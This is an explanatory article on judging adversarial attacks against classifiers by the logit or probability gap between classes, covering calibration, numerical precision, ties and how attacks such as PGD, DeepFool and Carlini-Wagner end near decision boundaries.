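# Narrow wins in adversarial attacks: judging attack success by the gap between classes

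## What is the gap between two classes, and how is it measured?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that causes the model to give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers use attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and they usually record only whether the predicted class changed. An attack therefore counts as the same success whether the wrong class scores far above the original class or barely above it. The gap between the two classes' scores distinguishes these cases.

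### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

A classifier with K classes computes K numbers for every input, one per class. These raw scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because the exponential function preserves order. Picking the class with the largest value is called argmax.

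An adversarial example is an input that lies close to a valid input but receives a different label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, from untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and their difficulty depends on the target, so they ran their attacks against a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. The original class is the one the model gave before the attack. Evaluations mostly start from correctly classified inputs, for which the original class is also the true class.

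How close two images are depends on how distance is measured, and three measures are common. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single color value. The same change can be small by one measure and large by another. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 1,024 pixels with three color values each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03, an L2 distance of 1.74 and an L0 distance of 1,024. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.73, but an L∞ distance of 1 and an L0 distance of 1.

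The distance budget, written ε, is the largest change an evaluation allows, measured in a stated norm. A fixed-budget attack searches for the strongest effect within ε, while a minimum-distance attack (called a zero-confidence attack in some papers) searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

Two figures summarize an attack's results over many inputs, and they have different denominators. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets the stated success criterion. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) attacked a film-review classifier that labeled 88.96 percent of unaltered reviews correctly. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, reduced this to 17.82 percent, which is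 the robust accuracy. The attack success rate was about 80 percent, measured over the reviews that the model originally got right.

### The gap and its sign

For an untargeted attack, the gap is the score of the leading wrong class minus the score of the original class:

gap = (largest z_i among the wrong classes) − z_original

The difference between two logits is a logit gap, and the difference between two softmax outputs is a probability gap. Either gap is negative when the original class scores higher, zero at a tie, and positive when a wrong class scores higher. An output with a gap close to zero on either side is a near tie. A small positive gap makes the attack a narrow success, and a small negative gap makes it a near miss, which the usual scoring counts as a failure. An evaluator who wants more than a change of label can set a minimum gap, κ, for the attack to reach.

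In a targeted attack, the gap uses the target class instead of the leading wrong class. The target can overtake the original class while a third class scores higher than both, so Carlini and Wagner compare the target with the highest of all the other logits. This gives the same gap as comparing it with the original class whenever the original class is the runner-up.

The label depends only on the sign of the gap. Take three attacked images with logit gaps of −0.01, 0.01 and 9. The usual scoring records one failure and two equal successes, although the first two outputs are nearly identical and the third is very different. The probability of the original class alone does not determine even the sign. An original class at 0.40 is no longer the predicted label if another class is at 0.45, while one at 0.30 is still the predicted label if its strongest rival is at 0.25. Gao, Wang and colleagues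 (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, therefore rank adversarial examples by the difference between two classes rather than by how far the true class's probability has fallen.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image models with projected gradient descent, a method that takes repeated small steps in a harmful direction and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. They ran the attack for 10 steps and again for 200. On ViT-B/16, 60.1 percent of images survived the 10-step attack and 8.4 percent survived the 200-step attack. Across the 42 models, the survival rate after 10 steps, which depends only on the sign of each gap, had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the later loss, so it did not predict which models would lose the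 most. The size of the gaps was more informative. The extra distance that the 10-step attack had moved the gap beyond a single step, suitably normalized, had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. This statistic is one component of the final gap, so the finding is a reason to record gaps but does not support any particular threshold.

The leading wrong class can change during an attack, so Huang and colleagues also had to decide which wrong class to measure against. They chose the nearest one on the clean image and kept it throughout. When they instead chose again at each altered image, the correlation was 0.797, so the choice mattered little in their data. It can matter a great deal for a single image, because a third class may already have the highest score while the two classes being measured are still in their original order.

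Papers often call the gap the "margin", but they differ on its sign. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) defines the logit margin as the true class's score minus that of its strongest rival, so a positive value means the model is correct. Huang and colleagues do the same. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) subtract in the other order, so a positive value means the label is wrong. Carlini and Wagner subtract the target class's score from that of its strongest competitor, so their value falls as the attack progresses. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses "margin" in two senses, distinguishing the class margin, a difference between scores, from the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the label.

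### Converting between logits and probabilities

Both kinds of gap have the same sign, but their sizes can tell quite different stories. Write g for the logit gap. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the shared denominator, which leaves

p_other / p_original = e^g

The logit gap is therefore the logarithm of a ratio, while the probability gap is a plain difference. To connect them, replace p_other with e^g × p_original. The sum of the two probabilities becomes (e^g + 1) × p_original and their difference becomes (e^g − 1) × p_original. The difference divided by the sum is (e^g − 1) / (e^g + 1), which equals tanh(g/2), the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Multiplying back gives the conversion:

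p_other − p_original = (p_other + p_original) × tanh(g/2)

The probability gap depends both on how probable the two classes are relative to each other and on their combined share of the total probability. That share is always 1 when there are only two classes, but it can be tiny when there are a thousand.

Suppose a two-class model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.505 and the original class 0.495. The probability gap is 0.01, and the logit gap is ln(0.505/0.495), or 0.02. If a model with 1,000 classes gives the wrong class 0.02 and the original class 0.01, with the remaining 0.97 spread thinly over the other 998, the probability gap is again 0.01, but the logit gap is ln 2, or 0.69. The logit gap is larger in the second case because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the wrong class is twice as probable as the original instead of nearly equal to it.

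The difference matters in practice because anything that disturbs the result after the attack affects the label through the logits. If a disturbance moves every logit by at most η, the leading class's logit can fall by at most η and its rival's can rise by at most η, so the lead shrinks by at most 2η. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves this bound for a correct class in the lead, and the same argument applies to a wrong class that has just taken the lead. A lead of 0.02 is safe against any shift smaller than 0.01 per logit, and a lead of 0.69 against any shift smaller than about 0.35. The two outputs have equal probability gaps, but the second can withstand about 35 times as much disturbance. The bound describes the worst case, and even a large disturbance leaves the gap unchanged if it shifts both logits equally in the same direction.

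### Temperature and calibration

Many systems divide all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A logit gap of g then becomes g/T. With two classes and a logit gap of 2, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.88 and 0.12, a probability gap of 0.76. At T = 10 the logit gap is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the probability gap is 0.10. The label is the same in both cases, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits.

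Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, examine temperature scaling in general. As the temperature rises, the class probabilities approach equality, and as it falls toward zero, the leading class's probability approaches 1. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted label.

When there are more than two classes, temperature changes both factors in the conversion formula, and its effect on the probability gap can be uneven. For the two outputs that shared a probability gap of 0.01, halving the temperature doubles both logit gaps. The two-class probability gap rises to 0.02. In the thousand-class case, if the other 998 classes share their 0.97 equally, the leading pair moves from 0.02 and 0.01 to about 0.28 and 0.07, so the probability gap rises to about 0.21.

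Developers usually choose the temperature T to calibrate a model. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the standard definition of a calibrated model, which is that about a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, so a developer fits T on labeled examples kept apart from the training data and uses that value from then on. This changes the model's probability gaps but not its predictions.

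The gap can vary widely between classifiers with the same accuracy. Raina and colleagues changed only the temperature of their film-review classifier, which moved its mean confidence from 97.08 percent to 50.00007 percent in one variant and 99.98 percent in another. All three versions had an accuracy of 88.96 percent on unaltered reviews. In a two-class problem, the size of the probability gap is twice the confidence, minus one, so the mean gap was 0.94 in the original, 0.0000014 in the first variant and 0.9996 in the second. A rule that required a probability gap of at least 0.1 would reject nearly every result on the first variant and accept nearly every change of label on the second.

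Temperature can also disrupt an attack's search. The original classifier and its overconfident version always assign the same labels, so any altered review that fools the original also fools the overconfident version. Even so, Raina and colleagues found that 54.35 percent of reviews stayed correctly classified when TextFooler attacked the overconfident version directly, compared with 17.82 percent for the original. Attacks of this kind use changes in the predicted probability to choose their next step, but the overconfident version's probability stays near 1 for almost every input. Most of the added robustness disappeared when the researchers recalibrated the model.

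Models also differ without any such tampering. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 published CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*. Two had an average confidence of 0.948. Two others had logits so close to zero that even their most confident prediction stayed below 0.51, and the remaining fifteen averaged 0.666. If that limit of 0.51 also holds on attacked images, no attack on those two models could produce a probability gap of 0.6, even if it fully controlled the label. For one of the two, an attack using the standard training loss left accuracy at 52.34 percent, and the same attack with the logits rescaled first left it at 18.29 percent.

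A probability threshold is comparable across models only if their calibration is comparable, and good calibration on ordinary inputs does not guarantee good calibration on adversarial ones. A threshold on the logit gap does not depend on the other classes, but it does depend on the scale of the logits, because multiplying every logit by ten multiplies every gap by ten. One remedy is to divide the gap by a quantity that grows in the same proportion. The difference-of-logits ratio, which Gao and colleagues describe as part of a widely used set of attacks, divides it by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits. Huang and colleagues use the model's gradient at the clean image to predict the largest change in the gap within the budget, and divide by that. In their study, the normalized statistic had a rank correlation of 0.811 with later collapse, compared with 0.580 for the unnormalized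 version.

The logit gap is useful for comparisons within one model, such as whether one attack leaves a wider lead than another or whether a given disturbance could reverse that lead. The probability gap describes the difference in the confidence scores that a person or program would act on, but it means little without the temperature and the number of classes.

### Saturation and numerical precision

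Softmax can also destroy information. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format, float32, the larger of two probabilities rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17. Logit gaps of 20 and 200 therefore both give a probability gap of 1, an effect called saturation. The smaller probability still distinguishes them, because it is about 0.000000002 at a gap of 20, which float32 can store, but rounds to 0 at a gap of 200. Gaps of 200 and 300, however, give identical probabilities, and no later calculation can recover the difference from those probabilities.

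Carlini and Wagner found an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a network at a high temperature and then runs it at temperature 1. Training at temperature 100 made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. In most cases every probability except the largest rounded to zero, and so did the gradients that earlier attacks relied on. Earlier work had reported that the defense cut attack success from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logits directly, succeeded every time.

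It is safer to compute the gap from the logits, before softmax. If a service returns only probabilities, subtracting their logarithms gives the same gap, because the log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant shared by all classes, which cancels in the subtraction. Mattei and Loureiro use this equivalence to apply temperature scaling without access to the logits. Subtracting logarithms fails when a probability has rounded to 0, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and it becomes unreliable when the service rounds probabilities to a few decimal places.

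Near ties need precision for a different reason, since the gap is then a small difference between two much larger numbers. Khan and R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, recorded the top two logits of a small language model at 18,689 steps of text generation. At each step, such a model works as a classifier whose classes are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Their model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, in which neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The smallest nonzero gap in their data was exactly 0.125. They subtracted the logits in float32, but this could not restore digits that the model's arithmetic had already dropped. A two-class model in bfloat16 with logits of that size could not produce the output of 0.505 against 0.495. The nearest possible outputs would be a tie or about 0.53 against 0.47. In float32 the spacing over the same range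 is roughly 0.000002, so measuring a gap of 0.02 requires running the whole model at the higher precision.

### Exact ties

Coarse arithmetic also produces gaps of exactly zero. Khan and R found exact ties at 1.5 percent of their steps. *FACT* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, compared two mathematically equivalent ways of running the same models in bfloat16 and found different choices at 128 of 12,800 positions. In about 92 percent of those cases, the top two logits were exactly tied. Ties should be far rarer for image classifiers in float32, because float32 values are much more finely spaced, but an attack that stops at the first change of label works in the region where ties occur.

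Published definitions of success do not agree on what a tie means:

| Source | Quantity | Result of an exact tie |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | highest other logit − target logit | attack succeeds |
| *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* | highest wrong logit − original logit | attack succeeds |
| *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* | highest wrong score − true score | model is in error |
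| Huang and colleagues | true logit − chosen rival's logit | attack succeeds |
| Gao and colleagues | true logit − highest wrong logit | model is robust |

Software follows none of these rules, because an argmax function has to return one class and doesn't take the original class as an input. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torch.argmax* returns the first of several equal maxima. NumPy does the same, and TensorFlow now returns the smallest index. The outcome of a tie therefore depends on the order in which the classes are listed. In CIFAR-10, "cat" comes before "dog", so a tie between them yields "cat". The same pair of scores therefore counts as a failed attack if the picture shows a cat and a successful one if it shows a dog.

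Libraries differ in which index they return when several values tie for the maximum. An older page of the TensorFlow documentation doesn't guarantee any particular index. MindSpore, a machine-learning library, warns that its function may not return the first maximum on Ascend processors. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6.0 reported getting the last index from a row of equal values, and someone replied that they recalled the developers fixing this from version 1.7. A tied result can therefore change when someone runs the saved adversarial input through the model again, even if every logit is identical. Computing the gap and requiring it to be greater than zero gives the same verdict under all of these rules.

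## How do the gap and the distance budget change as an attack runs?

As an attack on a classifier moves the input farther from the original, the gap between the classes usually rises from a negative value, passes zero where the label flips, and becomes positive. Where the attack stops depends on what it optimizes. A small final gap can therefore mean that the model almost withstood the attack, or only that the attack's objective did not reward a larger gap.

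### Two aims and two stopping rules

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) score fixed-budget attacks by their success rate at the budget ε and minimum-distance attacks by the average distance they need to succeed.

The two aims also lead to different stopping rules. A fixed-budget attack runs for a set number of steps and keeps widening the gap after the label flips, unless its programmer adds an early stop. A minimum-distance attack requires only a wrong label. Once it has one, it moves back toward the original input and finishes at the decision boundary, where the two classes tie.

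A linear model shows both paths exactly. Suppose a two-class classifier takes 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has color values, and its logit gap is a weighted sum of them plus a constant:

gap(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_3072·x_3072 + b

Some weights are positive and some negative, but all have the same absolute value, about 0.0326, and together these absolute values sum to 100. The original image has a gap of −2, which gives the original class a probability of 0.88. The budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, and every color value is far enough from 0 and 1 to change by the full budget in either direction.

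### Projected gradient descent

The usual fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update as

x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each input value. The attack moves each value by the step size α, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, and Π projects the result back into the budget.

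In the linear model, each gradient entry has the same sign as the corresponding weight. A step of 2/255 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so every change increases the gap. Together, the changes increase it by 100 × 2/255, or 0.78.

| Steps taken | L∞ distance | Logit gap | Probability gap | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.76 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2/255 | −1.22 | −0.54 | 0.26 |
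| 2 | 4/255 | −0.43 | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6/255 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 8/255 | 1.14 | 0.51 | 1.42 |

The label flips during the third step. The loss rises smoothly through 0.69, its value at the tie, so the calculation has no discontinuity at the flip. The fourth step triples the logit gap without changing the label. A fifth step would move the image to a distance of 10/255, but the projection would return it to 8/255 and the gap would stay at 1.14.

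Neural networks show a similar plateau. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times from random points within the budget around the same image, using handwritten digits from MNIST and pictures from CIFAR-10. The loss rose steadily and leveled off after a few steps. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five images per collection and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, but granted that isolated points with a higher loss might exist.

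Their curves show the loss, which tracks the gap exactly only when there are two classes. With more classes, probability can shift from the true class to several others without making any of them much more likely than the true class. This is one reason some attacks maximize the gap itself.

In the example, an attack that stops at the first wrong label returns the image from the third step, with a probability gap of 0.17, although it could have reached 0.51 within the same budget. The result of stopping early also depends on the step size. Steps of 0.5/255 would end at 5.5/255 with a logit gap of 0.16, while a single step of 8/255 would end with a logit gap of 1.14. Each of these results counts as one success against the same model at the same budget.

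### The distance to the boundary and the cost of κ

A minimum-distance attack on the linear model ends between the distances that PGD reached after two steps and after three. If every input may change by at most d, input i can raise the gap by at most |w_i| × d, and all the inputs together can raise it by at most 100 × d. The gap has to rise by 2 for the two classes to tie, so the attack ends at d = 0.02, or 5.1/255.

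The same reasoning works for other ways of measuring distance. The largest rise that a change of size d can produce in a linear gap is d times the dual norm of the gap's gradient. For changes measured in L∞, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For changes measured in L2, it is the gradient's ordinary Euclidean length. This gives

distance to the boundary = |gap| / (dual norm of the gap's gradient)

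*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula for linear classifiers and extends it to other norms, including L∞. In the example, the gradient is the list of weights. Its Euclidean length is 1.80, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 2/1.80, or 1.11.

If the attack must reach a required gap κ, the gap has to rise by |gap| + κ, and the distance becomes

distance = (|gap| + κ) / (dual norm of the gap's gradient)

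Each unit of κ therefore adds 1 divided by the dual norm to the required distance. In the example that is 0.01, or 2.55/255. The total distance is 7.65/255 for κ = 1, just within the budget of 8/255, and 10.2/255 for κ = 2, so an evaluator would record this image as broken with κ = 1 but resistant with κ = 2. If the requirement is stated in probabilities instead, a probability gap of 0.5 needs a logit gap of 1.10 and a distance of 7.9/255, while a probability gap of 0.9 needs a logit gap of 2.94 and a distance of 12.6/255.

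The extra distance needed for each unit of κ also depends on the scale of the logits. If a developer multiplies every logit by 100, the gap and its gradient both grow a hundredfold and the distance to the boundary stays the same, but one unit of κ now requires an extra distance of only 0.0255/255. Defensive distillation enlarged the logits in Carlini and Wagner's networks by about that factor, so an attack would have needed much less extra distance to reach a κ of 1 there than on an ordinary network.

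Solving the formula for the gap shows what a fixed-budget result measures. In a linear model, the best gap available at budget ε is

gap at ε = (dual norm of the gap's gradient) × (ε − distance to the boundary)

If a model's boundary were 7.9/255 away, a full attack at 8/255 would end with a logit gap of about 0.04, and the model would have nearly resisted it. A minimum-distance attack can end with the same gap on the original example, even though the budget allowed a gap of 1.14. The size of a narrow gap is therefore evidence about the model only if the attack was designed to widen it.

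### DeepFool and its overshoot

Networks are not linear, so applying the formula once rarely gives a point on the boundary. DeepFool, an early minimum-distance attack, applies it repeatedly. At each step, it divides the size of the gap for each wrong class by the dual norm of that gap's gradient, both computed at the current point, and moves toward the class with the smallest result. It stops when the label changes.

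The leading wrong class is not always the nearest. In the linear approximation, a wrong class with a gap of −2 and a dual norm of 100 is 5.1/255 away, while one with a gap of −3 and a dual norm of 200 is 3.8/255 away, despite its lower score.

A curved example shows why the attack needs an additional push at the end. Let the gap along the attack's direction be −2 + 100t − 1,000t², where t is the L∞ distance. It starts with the same gap and slope as the linear model, but the slope weakens as t grows. DeepFool first moves to 5.1/255, where the gap is still −0.4 and the slope has fallen to 60. The second step reaches 6.8/255, where the gap is −0.04. The third reaches 7.04/255, where the gap is about −0.001. The boundary is at 7.05/255. Every step falls slightly short, so the search approaches the boundary without crossing it.

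Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that their algorithm often converged to a point on the boundary, so they multiply the finished change by 1 + η, with η set to 0.02. In the curved example, this overshoot moves the image to a distance of 7.18/255 and a logit gap of 0.02. In the linear example, it gives a distance of 5.2/255 and a gap of 0.04. Both are narrow successes, and rounding the pixels to whole values could undo either.

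DeepFool takes the step that looks best at each point, and the DeepFool paper states that this may miss the smallest possible change. Carlini and Wagner later compared it with their own attack, aimed at the easiest wrong class. On their CIFAR-10 network, the mean L2 distance was 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for their attack. On ImageNet, a collection of larger pictures in 1,000 classes, the distances were 0.91 and 0.32. An attack can therefore end at a near tie and still be several times farther from the original than necessary, because it can reach the boundary somewhere other than the closest point.

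### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack replaces the requirement of a wrong label with a penalty. It looks for the change δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · max(−gap, −κ)

where the gap is the target class's logit minus the highest of the others. The constant c sets how much the gap matters relative to the distance. While the gap is below κ, widening it reduces the total. Once it reaches κ the penalty is flat, so only the distance term still has a slope, and it pulls the image back toward the original. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues describe the resulting motion as an oscillation around the required gap. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main attacks, which puts the finish at a tie, and larger values to test whether examples carry over to other models.

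In the linear model, when c is below about 1.23, the penalty is too weak to move the input all the way to the boundary. At c = 1, for instance, the total is smallest at a gap of −0.37, so the attack fails with the input still on the original side. At any c above 1.23, the total is smallest exactly at the tie. Raising κ to 1 moves this minimum from an L2 distance of 1.11 to 1.66 and raises the smallest workable c to 1.84.

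In a real network, unlike in the linear model, a large c can leave the search at a poor solution, because the first steps mostly widen the gap and do little to limit the distance. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger changes. Their attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. In 70 percent of cases, the distance it found was within 5 percent of the best obtainable with any c, and in 98 percent of cases it was within 30 percent.

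Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needs a different penalty. The L∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent keeps shrinking one value while another grows to replace it. Their attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold, which starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below the threshold, the attack lowers it by 10 percent and runs again. It stops when any change stays above the threshold.

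### Attacks that follow the boundary

Later attacks were designed to spend less time crossing back and forth over the boundary. MarginAttack, introduced in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019), alternates between restoration and projection moves. A restoration move uses the linear formula to jump toward the boundary by the shortest apparent route, much like a DeepFool step. A projection move then reduces the distance to the original image while trying to keep the gap nearly unchanged, which in the L2 version means sliding along the boundary. In the linear model, one full restoration move would be enough. On a curved boundary, the first jump usually lands in the wrong place, and the projection moves correct it.

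A projection move can return the input to its original label, so the attack ends with only restoration moves (20 in the experiments) to make sure the final label is wrong. The authors also mention the common practice of requiring a small positive gap instead of an exact tie, which amounts to using a tiny κ.

On a CIFAR-10 model, MarginAttack fooled 73.9 percent of images within an L2 distance of 25, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled 71.8 percent with ten rounds of search over c, and DeepFool fooled 52.6 percent. With the same number of steps, MarginAttack took 51 seconds on a batch of 200 images, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 350 seconds, and DeepFool took 21 seconds.

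An evaluator can compare the two families by their success rates at the same distance budget. A minimum-distance attack gives a success rate at every budget, since the evaluator only has to count the images whose distance falls within that budget. On an MNIST model hardened by training on PGD's examples, MarginAttack succeeded on 11.16 percent of images within an L∞ distance of 0.3, against 10.38 percent for PGD with the cross-entropy loss. These rates are close, but they don't show whether the gaps are similar, because PGD uses the rest of the budget to widen them. Finding the smallest distance with a fixed-budget attack takes more work, because the evaluator has to repeat the attack at many budgets. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues call this effective but computationally demanding.

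Their own attack, boundary projection, has two stages. It moves along the gradient until the label flips, then travels along the boundary to reduce the L2 distance. If the label reverts, it steps back across the boundary. They contrast it with decoupling direction and norm, an attack that controls the distance directly. It shrinks the permitted distance by a fixed percentage after every success and enlarges it by the same percentage after every failure. At a rate of 5 percent in the linear example, its L2 distance would oscillate around 1.11, and its closest success would have a logit gap of at most about 0.1.

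Decision-based attacks follow the boundary with less information, because they use only the predicted label. The boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, starts from an input that already has a wrong label. It proposes random moves and gradually gets closer to the original input while keeping that label. Zhang, Chang and colleagues note that it resembles MarginAttack, which calculates its direction instead of sampling it.

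The gap therefore shrinks as the attack runs, the opposite of what happens with PGD. In the linear example, a starting point 20/255 from the original, in the direction of the wrong class, has a logit gap of 5.8, which falls toward zero as the attack reduces the distance toward 5.1/255. Since the attacker never sees a score, they cannot set κ directly. They can only stop earlier or move farther past the boundary afterward, and in this model each extra 1/255 of distance adds 0.39 to the logit gap.

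### Where curvature breaks the formula

The distance formula assumes that the gap's gradient stays the same up to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this when they moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to its adversarial example. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. They measured one logit on undefended networks, so their result does not guarantee that the gap has a constant slope on other models or beyond the boundary.

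In the curved example, the formula puts the boundary at 5.1/255 when it is at 7.05/255. The formula is further off on the gap, since a full attack at 8/255 finishes with a logit gap of 0.15 instead of 1.14. The slope at the boundary is down to 45, so κ initially requires extra distance at a rate of 5.7/255 per unit, more than twice the linear rate, and the rate keeps rising. The gap peaks at 0.5, so no budget would satisfy κ = 1 in that direction. An evaluator can't predict this from the gradient at the original image, and has to run the attack with κ in place to find out how much distance κ adds.

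The gap can also curve simply because of the scale used to measure it. The linear model's logit gap has a constant slope, but its probability gap follows an S-shaped curve. At the original image, the formula applied to the probability gap gives a distance of 9.2/255, which is outside the budget, while the true distance is 5.1/255. If the logit gap starts at −10, the formula gives about 110, although the true distance is 0.1 and color values only run from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with losses built on probabilities. For one such loss, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked for the whole search.

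The linear picture can fail in two other ways. The leading wrong class may change during the attack, which replaces one slope with another. The boundary may also bend around the original image. MarginAttack's convergence proof allows this only if the boundary curves less tightly than a sphere that is centered on the image and touches the boundary. If the boundary curved more tightly, neighboring points on it would be closer to the image than the point of contact, so that point would not be a minimum of the distance.

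### Does the starting gap predict the distance?

If the dual norm were the same for every image, images with larger starting gaps would always lie farther from the boundary, and the gap alone would rank them by how hard they are to attack. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model with this ordering margin-consistent. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance budget, a single threshold on the logit gap can separate the images an attack can flip from those it can't.

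They tested 32 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Computing the true distance to the boundary is intractable for a deep network, so they estimated it on 10,000 test images by running FAB, a minimum-distance attack, with no limit on the distance. To check the estimates, they compared the share of correctly classified images with distances above 8/255 with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, gives at that budget. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

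They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of images. A pair agrees if the image with the larger gap is also farther from the boundary. Tau is 1 if all pairs agree and 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.75 means that 87.5 percent of pairs agree.

| Models | Number | Kendall's tau | Detection: false alarms at 95 percent caught |
|---|---|---|---|
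| CIFAR-10, excluding the two below | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13 to 33 percent |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12 to 30 percent |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.43 | 83 percent |
| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 0.28 | 83 percent |

The last column shows how well the starting logit gap identifies vulnerable images. For each model, Ngnawé and colleagues set a threshold on the gap that caught 95 percent of the images vulnerable at 8/255, then counted how many of the remaining images it flagged by mistake. On DI0 and XU80 it flagged most of them, so the starting gap is nearly useless for identifying vulnerable images on those two models. The correlation also held in smaller tests on five ImageNet models (tau between 0.63 and 0.78) and on ten CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks (tau between 0.66 and 0.80).

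The two failures, XU80 and DI0, both come from training methods that try to increase the distance to the boundary directly. That may have changed the slope differently for different images, but two models are too few to confirm this. Low robustness does not explain the failures, since XU80 kept 63.89 percent accuracy under attack, one of the highest figures among the CIFAR-10 models. Unequal weights in the final layer do not explain them either, since correcting for those weights raised DI0's tau only from 0.28 to 0.32.

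Ngnawé and colleagues propose that the relation holds where the network's earlier layers preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. A limit on the slope alone is not enough. If the dual norm never exceeds 100, an image with a gap of −2 is at least 5.1/255 from the boundary and one with a gap of −1 is at least 2.55/255 away, but the second image may still be farther. For DI0 and XU80, a small additional network, trained on 5,000 images with estimated distances, partly recovered the information about distance from the network's internal features and raised tau to 0.57 and 0.62.

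When the study's minimum-distance attack finished, 99 percent of the adversarial images had a logit gap of 0.17 or less on all but four of the models listed. On those four, the 99th percentile was between 0.61 and 1.64, so even an attack built to stop at the boundary leaves a few images some way past it.

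## What happens when an attack maximises the gap itself?

Robust accuracy counts every image that keeps its correct label, however narrowly the correct class leads. When the lead is narrow, it may be that no attack could flip the image within the budget, or that the attack used searched in a poor direction. Researchers have therefore designed attacks that maximise the gap itself. On most models, these attacks flip more images than attacks that maximise cross-entropy, so the same model's measured robust accuracy is lower.

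### Near misses in a robust accuracy figure

In a linear model whose gap has a dual norm of 100, a full attack at 8/255 that ends with a logit gap of −0.05 has found the best result the budget allows, because the boundary is 8.13/255 away. In a neural network, an attack can end with the same gap even though a different direction within the budget would have crossed the boundary. The size of the gap does not show whether such a direction exists, so an evaluator has to attack the image again in another way.

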